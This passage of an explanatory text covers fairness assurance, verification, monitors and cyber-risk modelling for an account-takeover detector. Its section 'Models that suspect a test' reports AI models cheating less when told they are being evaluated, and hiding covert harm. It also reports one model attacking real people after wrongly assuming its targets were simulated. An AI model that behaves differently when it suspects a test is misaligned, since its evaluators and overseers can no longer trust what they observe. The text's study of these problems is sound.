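The EU's AI Act sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems, but no general numerical targets for accuracy or fairness. Under Article 10, providers must check their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also guard against biased outputs becoming its future training data, as could happen with B's unreported takeovers. The Act doesn't specify whether a system should satisfy separation or sufficiency, or how large a gap is allowed.

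Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

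One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Until more appear, each provider has to justify its own view of what level is "appropriate".

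The account system probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because the entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The entry would cover a bank that used similar scores to decide who gets a loan.

### Writing the argument down

A regulator or an angry customer may ask, years later, why the company chose this design. The company can prepare by writing an assurance case. This is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each claim, that others can check and challenge. Engineers have long written such cases to argue that dangerous systems are safe. Kaas and colleagues extend the method to fairness. Their example is an AI tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

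Kaas and colleagues want developers to start arguing for a system's fairness at the design stage. Teams often assess fairness only between development and release, when the symptoms of a problem are easier to treat than its cause. Kaas and colleagues also want developers to justify their choice of measure, because a system can easily satisfy a measure without being fair, for example by selecting one woman for every man regardless of merit. They cite COMPAS as a failure to provide this justification, since its maker has never made public its reasons for preferring some fairness measures over others.

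If the account company kept its single threshold of 0.50, a summary of its case might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No rule using the current scores does less total harm, if a missed takeover is as bad as 1 to 9 wrongful locks |
| Conditions | Suspicious sessions of retail customers in A and B, with takeovers as common as in the test data |
| Evidence | Outcomes of 2,000 sessions, calibration results for each region, a customer survey about the ratio |
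| Compromise | The system locks 10.6% of innocent sessions in A and 3.8% in B, and misses 17.5% of takeovers in A and 34% in B |
| Unmet limits | Missed takeovers exceed 20% overall, and the gap in false positive rates exceeds 3 points |
| Rejected alternative | Catching more in B would equalise true positive rates, but would add 82.5 units of harm at a ratio of 4 and require a separate rule for B |
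| Reasons to reopen the decision | At a ratio of 4, evidence that more than a fifth of B's sessions scored 0.10 are takeovers |
| Responsibility | The executive who approved the ratio and waived the unmet limits, and the date of the next review |

A reviewer might accept every measurement in this record but still believe that a missed takeover is as bad as 15 wrongful locks. The record shows exactly where that reviewer and the company disagree. At a ratio of 15, the company should also lock the sessions scored 0.10.

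## Building the requirements in and testing that they hold

The account company's record of its compromise describes how the system treated 2,000 past sessions. To get the same properties next year, the company has to build its requirements into the system and then collect evidence that they hold.

### Where to intervene

A company can enforce a requirement by changing the training data, the training itself or the system's output, or by overriding decisions while the system runs.

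| Where | What the account company could do | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone customers to find unreported takeovers, or give takeovers in B more weight | The training data | No guarantee about what the model learns |
| Training | Penalise differences between the regions' scores | Control of the training | May worsen a kind of fairness that the penalty leaves out |
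| Output | Use a different threshold in each region | Scores, and each customer's region | Can't add information that the scores lack |
| Operation | Override some locks as they happen | Authority over live decisions | Treatment can depend on who came earlier |

Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that companies often can't change the data or the training, because a vendor controls both. Correcting the output works with any model that produces scores, but only better data or training can make the scores more accurate.

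### When output corrections help

Narla tested a popular output correction, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which chooses a separate threshold for each group. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two of them used the same law school data. Narla trained two or three standard models for each evaluation, 21 in all, and corrected them for demographic parity. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

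| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, ignoring groups with fewer than 30 test records | 38.5 | 18.7 |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| The same, with thresholds chosen on held-out data | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

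The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Tiny groups caused most of the failures among the large gaps. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single decision could move a group's rate from 0% to 100%. Without such groups, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a random forest, which can almost memorise its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records work poorly on new ones. Choosing the thresholds on held-out data solved the problem.

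Narla advises measuring the gap before correcting it, since a correction can create a disparity where there was hardly any. The evidence for this is thin, because the four cases with small gaps come from two loan datasets and none of the gaps exceeded 3.1 points after correction.

A more worrying case is a consumer loan model that predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Correcting it brought this ratio to almost 1, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. Some of the increase may come from the software balancing accuracy on defaulters and non-defaulters, an effect Narla did not measure separately. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the ratio would have approved a model that wrongly predicts default for many people.

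### Training that can end without a model

An output correction comes with no promise about new cases. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, do make such a promise, and return no model at all if they can't keep it. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software that works as follows:

1. The user writes each requirement as an inequality and chooses δ, the acceptable probability of violating it. For example, the account company might require that the system miss at most 20% of takeovers, with δ = 5%.
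2. The algorithm splits the data into candidate data and safety data.
3. It uses the candidate data to train one model, aiming for the best performance that seems to meet the requirements.
4. It tests this model on the safety data, which played no part in the training, and calculates a cautious upper limit on the error.
5. If the upper limit satisfies the requirement, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

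One way to calculate the upper limit is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the observed rate in n cases:

upper limit = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose a retrained model misses 45 of the 300 takeovers in the safety data, or 15%. The margin is 7.1 points, which puts the upper limit at 22.1%, so the company gets no model. With 600 takeovers and the same miss rate, the upper limit would be just under 20% and the model would pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it works for any quantity between 0 and 1. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives an upper limit of about 19% from the original 300 takeovers, so the company could reject a usable model by using Hoeffding's inequality instead.

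The guarantee is that the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that violates the requirement. This doesn't mean that 95% of the models it returns are good. If every candidate were bad, a few would still pass, and every returned model would be bad. The company also can't keep retrying with the same safety data. If each of 20 bad candidates had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

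Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the method on invented house prices, requiring predictions to be about equally accurate in two postal areas. Ordinary linear regression always violated this requirement and the Seldonian models never did, but the Seldonian models were less accurate overall. The algorithm also needed about 1,000 records to return a model. Hoag and colleagues report that in earlier studies on real data, accuracy often fell little or not at all.

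"No Solution Found" can mean either that there is too little data or that the requirements contradict each other, which more data won't resolve.

### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each decision before it takes effect and can override it. A safety shield typically works out the situations from which harm can still be avoided, whatever happens next, and blocks any action that would take the system out of them. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested such shields on simulated cars, including shields that allow for delays in what the car observes. For the account system, a simple safety shield could block every transfer from a locked account.

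Fairness is harder to enforce in this way because a gap in lock rates results from many decisions rather than any single lock. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) solves this by planning ahead. For each case, the shield receives the person's group, the system's recommendation and a penalty for overriding it. The shield guarantees that the gap between groups will be within a limit after a fixed number of decisions, however the cases turn out, and it does so with the lowest expected total penalty.

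The calculation works backwards from the end. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after a history h of cases and decisions. After the last decision, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that,

v(h) = Σ P(next case) × min{v(h, case, follow), cost + v(h, case, override)}.

Many fairness measures depend only on the counts in each group, not the order of the cases, so a computer can prepare a shield for 100 decisions in about a second.

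Suppose the gap in lock rates may not exceed 10 percentage points over 50 sessions, and 49 have already happened. The system has locked 4 of 16 sessions in A (25%) and 5 of 33 in B (15.2%). If the last session is in B, leaving it open would lower B's rate to 14.7% and push the gap above 10 points, so the shield locks it even if it looks innocent. If the last session is in A, locking it would raise A's rate to 29.4%, so the shield leaves it open even if its score is 0.90.

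Because the shield plans ahead, it would usually have made a less risky override earlier, perhaps on a session scored 0.50. But if letting a thief in is the only way to satisfy the fairness limit, the shield will do it. The company therefore needs to decide whether the fairness limit or the safety of a particular account takes priority.

On four standard datasets, models without a shield exceeded the demographic parity limits in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity limits in 65%, while models with a shield never exceeded either. With a limit of 10 points, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9%. Enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by only 2% to 3% on a bank's marketing data but by 52% to 60% on a German credit dataset. The larger losses probably occurred because equal opportunity depends on outcomes that are available to the shield only after its decision.

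A shield reused every quarter can meet the limit each quarter and still break it over a year. Suppose A has 1 session and B has 49 in the first quarter, and the system locks none. In the second quarter A has 49 and B has 1, and the system locks them all. The two groups have equal lock rates in each quarter, but over the half-year the system has locked 98% of A's sessions and 2% of B's. Cano and colleagues also built shields that account for the whole history at the start of each period. These met the limits in every simulated run, but they are guaranteed to do so only if both groups appear often enough. For equal opportunity, that condition held in only half of the runs.

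### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper bound ≈ 3/n.

The company wants its AI assistant never to unlock an account for somebody who hasn't proved their identity. After 1,000 test requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 requests a year from impostors would unlock 30 accounts. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 in total if one fails. The trials have to be independent, so 300 requests reworded 1,000 times each don't count as 300,000 trials.

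A gap between groups has two sources of error, one from each group. The margin of its 95% confidence interval is roughly

1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

The account system's 16.5-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of 10.7 points, which gives the interval of about 6 to 27 points mentioned earlier. To measure a gap to within 5 points when both rates are near 80%, the company needs about 490 real takeovers in each region. In region B, where one suspicious session in ten is a takeover, that requires about 4,900 suspicious sessions, all with reliable records of what happened. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many sessions.

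Innocent sessions are much more common. When false positive rates are near 10%, about 770 innocent sessions per region are enough to measure the gap to within 3 points, and the company already has 800 in A and 900 in B. It can therefore compare wrongful locks across the two regions fairly precisely, but protection from thieves much less so.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover every possible input, while testing covers only a sample. The property usually verified is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. A proof of local robustness applies only to that input and the small changes around it. No useful classifier can be robust in this way around every input, because some inputs always lie right next to the boundary between two answers.

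Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, at TU Wien and the Austrian Institute of Technology, avoid this problem by making an exception for uncertain answers. Their condition is

if x and x′ are close, and the network's confidence in its answer for x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same answer,

for every pair of inputs x and x′. For robustness, "close" means that every feature is nearly the same. For fairness, it means that the sensitive attribute differs and all other features are the same or nearly so.

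To check the condition, the researchers join two copies of the network, so that each pair of inputs becomes a single input to the combined network. A program called Marabou then searches for a pair that violates the condition. Finding one gives a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the condition holds. Marabou handles only functions made of straight segments, so the researchers approximate the network's final step, which turns its outputs into probabilities. They limit the resulting error in confidence to 1 percentage point when there are two possible answers, but the same formula gives a limit of 51 points for ten answers, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

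They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on standard datasets and checked them for fairness.

| Data and attribute | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 50% | Proved | 10 seconds |
| German credit, age | 50% | Proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 99% | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 99.9% | Proved | 2 hours 51 minutes |

For sex, the COMPAS network had counterexamples at every confidence level. A proof that holds only above 99.9% confidence may cover few real defendants.

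The condition is also closer to fairness through unawareness than to the group criteria. The account company could probably satisfy it by deleting the region from the inputs, but proving that it holds wouldn't limit the gap in false positive rates. A counterexample can mislead too, since it might describe a combination of age and criminal record that no real person has.

The largest obstacle to verification is scale, because leading language models have billions of parameters. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) presents a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning systems. Better tools make it easier to state what a network should do, but they don't by themselves make it feasible to prove that a large language model does it.

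### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about ordinary software have long required much skilled human work, but this is changing fast. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math announced that its agents had taken 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

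A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so it hardly matters whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI-written proofs could therefore make it easy for the account company to verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that blocks transfers from locked accounts. Deciding what to prove would then take more work than proving it. Suppose an agent proves that no transfer leaves a locked account, but its definition of "transfer" leaves out card payments. The proof is valid, but a thief can still spend money from a locked account by card. Someone at the company has to read the definitions to catch such omissions.

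There is no agreed statement of what it means to treat customers fairly, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says long before anyone proved it. A proof about a learned model also depends on a description of the data the model will receive. Wing suggests checking this description with statistical tools, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it as problems appear.

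Faster proof-writing also doesn't help when a network doesn't meet the requirement. The COMPAS network treats some pairs of people differently because of their sex, so the developer would have to change the network or weaken the requirement. At least for now, proofs about large networks are difficult because they take a lot of computation as well as a lot of writing. AI may find better methods, but the two mathematical projects don't show that it has.

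### What no verifier can do

Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a limit on verification that no improvement in AI can remove. A property of what programs compute is "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others don't. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property.

We can see why with a property such as "never unlocks an account for an impostor". For any program H that never touches an account, we can write a new program that runs H and then, if H finishes, unlocks an account for an impostor. The new program is safe exactly when H runs forever. A verifier that always answered correctly could therefore tell whether any such H finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

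The theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Marabou can check its small networks because they perform a fixed number of simple steps. A verifier can also return "don't know" for difficult programs, and engineers can write programs that are easy to verify. The theorem also doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its length.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Even if a system is safe today, no algorithm can decide in every case whether its next version will be. He concludes that only narrow systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep an automatic guarantee. Melo and colleagues (2025) would instead restrict AI to finite systems that are certain to halt and can therefore be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita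 replies that this works for one system at a time but not for all the systems it might turn into.

His conclusion is too strong as practical advice. The company could require every update to come with a proof that the new version meets the requirements, including the rule that later updates need proofs too. It wouldn't need an algorithm that judges every possible update correctly. This would reject some safe updates, which seems acceptable for a system that locks accounts. An unsafe update would get through only if the specification or the checker were wrong. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code among the possible containment strategies, and says each of them gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

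### Changed conditions and monitors

The guarantees differ in how well they survive a change in conditions. The Seldonian guarantee and the 3/n rule in their basic form apply only to cases like those in the tests, so they may fail as soon as thieves invent a new method. The proofs about small networks cover all inputs, but no longer apply once somebody retrains the network. The guarantee from a shield for demographic parity is the most robust, because the gap depends only on decisions that the shield controls. If its forecasts are wrong, the shield may interfere with decisions more than necessary, but the gap stays within the limit as long as both groups appear often enough.

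Most systems therefore need monitoring in operation. Narla recommends a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small excesses over time. In his version, each observation adds however much the gap exceeds 11 points, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 10. The account system's lock rates differ by 15 points, so each month would add 4 points and the alarm would come in the third month.

When Narla ran this monitor on the 21 corrected models, it flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more within eight steps of a simulated deterioration and never flagged the other seven. This simulation shows how the monitor works, but not how often fairness deteriorates in practice, because Narla chose the size of the deterioration.

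In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) designed monitors for systems whose decisions change the people they judge. In their example, a bank approves the same share of eligible applicants in two groups, one poorer than the other. If more borrowers in the poorer group default, that group's average credit score falls and the gap between the groups grows. After each loan, the monitor estimates the current gap in average scores and how far off the estimate might be. Ordinary statistical formulas don't work here because each loan affects later ones, so the researchers derived their own error limits.

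Such a monitor doesn't require knowledge of how the bank makes its decisions, so a regulator or other outsider could run one. But it needs data on each applicant's group and credit score, the bank's decision and whether the person repaid. It also needs a rule for how each event changes the average. For example, if one person's score rises by 1 point in a group of N people, the average rises by 1/N. Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors only in simulations, where all this information was available. Some of the information needed to monitor account takeovers would be missing, because a monitor can't count the victims in B who never complain, so the company would have to keep phoning samples of customers.

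### Models that suspect a test

The account system's risk model can't distinguish a test from a real login, but the company's AI assistant might. If it can, even 300,000 trials without a failure would show only how the assistant behaves when it detects a likely test.

OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers only one task, chosen because it was likely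 to show an effect.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes noticing a test from acting differently because of it. A model that often notices tests can still be trustworthy if it behaves the same way regardless. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

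*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. If so, ordinary tests would make a model look safer than it is.

But a model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model believed nothing was real.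 A model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it with real customers.

The company can estimate the effect for its own assistant by running the same requests with and without a hint that they are a test. If the assistant makes more mistakes without the hint, the company should trust only the results from those runs, and even these may be too optimistic if the assistant can recognise a test unaided. Checking a random sample of real decisions avoids this problem, but by the time a check finds a wrongly unlocked account, a thief may already have used it.

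Another AI system could check the assistant's actions and written reasoning before an account is unlocked. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For the most serious mistake, the company would do better to rely on ordinary software that keeps an account locked until the customer has passed an identity check, whatever the assistant decides.

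## Applying the procedure to cyber risk

Thefts from customers' accounts are part of the company's cyber risk, the harm that attacks on its computer systems could cause. Cyber risk analysts also write down what could go wrong, estimate how likely and harmful it is, and decide how much risk to tolerate. But successful attacks are rare, victims often don't notice them, and attackers respond to what defenders do.

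### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation assigns each scenario a likelihood and a severity. Risk modelling is called threat modelling when the scenario includes someone who intends the harm.

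A well-established method for the estimates is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with fairness. In its simplest form,

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × average loss per success.

Analysts can estimate the middle factor with an attack tree, which has the thief's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. At an AND node the thief needs every step to succeed, and at an OR node any one step is enough. Suppose the 2,000 suspicious sessions in the example occurred in one month, and thieves make 9,000 attempts a year. In each attempt, the thief tries a stolen password and sends the customer a fake message asking for the current one.

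| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The stolen password still works | 20% |
| The fake message tricks the customer | 25% |
| The thief gets in (OR) | 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40% |
| The detector leaves the session open | 23% |
| The thief moves money out before the customer notices | 50% |
| The theft succeeds (AND) | 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.50 = 4.6% |

The thieves get in 300 times a month, as in the example, or 3,600 times a year, and complete 414 thefts a year. If the average theft is €2,000, the expected loss is €828,000 a year.

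The detector's miss rate is one factor in the product, so halving it would halve the loss. Its false positive rate isn't in the tree, because a wrongful lock doesn't require a thief. Catching more takeovers in B would save €198,000 a year, but the extra wrongful locks would do €445,500 of harm, which a company that looked only at the tree would miss. A missed takeover costs €1,000 on average here, since half the thieves fail to move any money. The company rates a missed takeover as four times as bad as a wrongful lock, so each wrongful lock does €250 of harm.

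### The worst years

An expected loss reveals little about how bad a year can get. Analysts therefore often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random number of thefts and a random loss for each, adds up the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a year's loss will exceed any given amount. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) draws the losses from a log-normal distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large, but warns that even this understates the most extreme losses.

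A shared cause can matter more than the size of each theft. If every theft took €2,000 and thefts were independent, losses in the worst 1% of years would average about €940,000, only 13% above the overall mean. If, in one year out of a hundred, thieves found a trick that kept every takeover's score below 0.50, they would complete about 1,800 thefts that year and take €3.6 million. That would raise the expected yearly loss by only 3% but nearly quadruple the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

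Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, found signs of such clustering in real data. They predicted which of 110,924 computers at 23 organisations would be involved in a security incident the following week. Even after they corrected the predictions to match the overall frequency of incidents, the total number of affected computers varied much more than it would have if incidents were independent. Adding up risks computer by computer may therefore understate the risk that many computers are affected in the same week.

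### Updating the estimates

Experts usually build attack trees by hand. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that such models scale poorly and inherit the expert's assumptions. A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which influence which, and each quantity has a probability given its causes. When new evidence arrives, a computer recalculates the other probabilities.

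Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that thieves have a new tool that raises the miss rate from 23% to 92%. It then examines a randomly chosen takeover and finds that the detector missed it. The probability that the tool exists becomes

0.10 × 0.92 / (0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.23) = 31%.

A second miss raises it to 64%. By then the estimated chance of missing the next takeover has risen from 30% to 67%, whereas an attack tree with a fixed miss rate would still show 23%.

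Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks for AI-related cyber risk because they can combine test results, incident records and expert opinion. Heat maps, which grade risks as low, medium or high, are too coarse to show a small increase in what AI can do. But a network needs regular maintenance, including changes to its arrows. Some of the evidence may be biased, since companies that sell protection against phishing have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

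### Attackers who use AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that FAIR and similar methods were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Jackson and colleagues describe a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, using the formula

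yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

They broke each attack into broad tactics, such as gaining access or moving between machines, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every tactic succeeds, so they multiplied the tactics' probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. They chose tactics over attack trees because a detailed tree describes one particular network, while each scenario covers many.

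Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts for all nine scenarios. According to the simulated experts, the AI available in October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

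The numbers are very uncertain. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. In two scenarios AI seemed to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures for "current" AI are also more than a year old.

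The account company can still use such a model to see what matters most. If AI doubled the number of attempts and made fake messages work 50% of the time instead of 25%, thieves would get in 10,800 times a year. If the company kept the same detector, expected losses would triple to about €2.5 million.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one login in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 99% of hostile logins and 1% of innocent ones. Among a million logins, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Its precision is

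99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%,

so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Catching the last hostile login would raise precision only to 0.99%. To make half the alarms correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded from this kind of arithmetic that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector.

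The account system reaches a precision of 66% because it checks only sessions that an earlier filter has marked as suspicious. Suppose the 300 monthly takeovers occur among three million logins. To produce the example's 2,000 suspicious sessions, the filter can mark only 1,700 of the innocent logins, or 0.057%. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would mark about 30,000 innocent logins, and takeovers would make up only 1% of suspicious sessions instead of 15%.

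The rarity of incidents also makes some quality measures look better than they should. In Peters and Eian's data, only 0.134% of weekly observations involved an incident, so their best model's accuracy of 99.87% means little. The model ranked observations much better than chance, but its average precision across thresholds was only about 23%. Its average calibration error was 0.094 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but 70% of the base rate.

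*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting helps if more evidence arrives. In the example of one hostile login in 10,000, a second alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to almost 50%, if the two alarms' errors were independent. But a thief can use the wait to empty the account, so the company should hold outgoing payments while it waits.

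### Attacks that nobody records

The company did not record the 20 unreported takeovers in B because it seldom investigates sessions it left open. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a system's decisions determine which outcomes its owner sees. Similarly, a bank that rejects a suspicious application never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud.

If the filter missed another 100 takeovers a month, the filter and detector together would miss 169 of 400, or 42%, while the company's table still showed 23%. Phoning customers at random would barely help, because the company would need about 30,000 calls to find one of these takeovers. It could instead hire testers to imitate thieves, since it would know the right answer for each test, but this would measure only the attacks that the testers think of.

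Missing records can also distort later predictions. In Peters and Eian's model, the strongest predictor of an incident was whether the same computer had one the week before, so a computer with an undetected break-in would look safer than it was. They also acknowledge that the data exclude computers without adequate monitoring, so the total risk may be higher than the model estimates.

### Thieves who choose their region

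The detector catches 82.5% of takeovers in A and 66% in B, so a thief is almost twice as likely to get past it in B. If thieves can easily choose which region's customers to attack or imitate, they will prefer B. The table compares the total harm from the three earlier policies, assuming each region's detection rate stays the same when thieves move.

| Policy | Thieves stay where they are | All thieves go where detection is lower |
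|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 395 | 527 |
| Catch more in B | 477.5 | 477.5 |
| Catch less in A | 494 | 494 |

With one threshold, missed takeovers would rise from 69 to 102. Raising detection in B to match A would then protect takeover victims equally and reduce total harm. This becomes the better policy once about five eighths of the thieves in A are willing to move, but innocent customers in B would still face more lockouts.

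Retraining the detector on recent data wouldn't solve the problem for long. If all the thieves moved to B, a session there that used to score 0.10 would have a 25% chance of being a takeover, and every lock in A would be wrongful. A retrained system would tighten its rules in B and relax them in A, and the thieves would go back to A, whereas detecting takeovers at equal rates in A and B removes their reason to move.

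*Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) studies a related problem in which people can't change groups but can decide whether to commit crimes. Their decision depends on what they could earn legally and on how likely the police are to check them. Policing is fair in the model if the police check both groups with the same intensity.

Moving checks from one group to another reduces crime if the second group contains more people who are close to indifferent between crime and legal work. If 100 fewer checks in the first group tempt two more people into crime, and 100 more checks in the second deter five, the move prevents three crimes. If the numbers were reversed, fairer policing would increase crime by three. Persico expresses the exact conditions by comparing the distributions of legal earnings in the two groups. Average crime rates alone therefore can't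 show which policy prevents more crime.

Knowles, Persico and Todd, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, likewise find that making the police colour-blind can increase the efficiency of drug searches. The account company has to check whether many thieves would move, and whether attacks in A and B are worth about the same to them. If the accounts in A held far more money, thieves might accept the higher risk there.

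### Evidence from fraud detection

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, used more than 500,000 applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They randomly assigned applicants to two artificial groups so that fraud was four times as common in one. As in A and B, every kind of model they trained wrongly flagged innocent applicants more often in the group with more fraud, and missed fraud more often in the other. Because the groups were artificial, the experiment shows how models respond to unequal base rates, but not whether the bank treated any real group unfairly.

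They also explain how fraudsters' choices can make a model's error rates differ by age even when base rates are equal. Fraudsters tend to claim to be older, because older people get more credit, and to apply with fake email addresses. A suspicious address is then a better sign of fraud among supposedly older applicants than among younger ones.

*Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues at Adobe, 2022) reports that a model for detecting payment fraud had very different error rates across countries, although its developers had left out all protected attributes. The researchers reject demographic parity for this task because fraud rates differ so much by country. They reduced the differences in error rates by choosing a separate threshold for each country.

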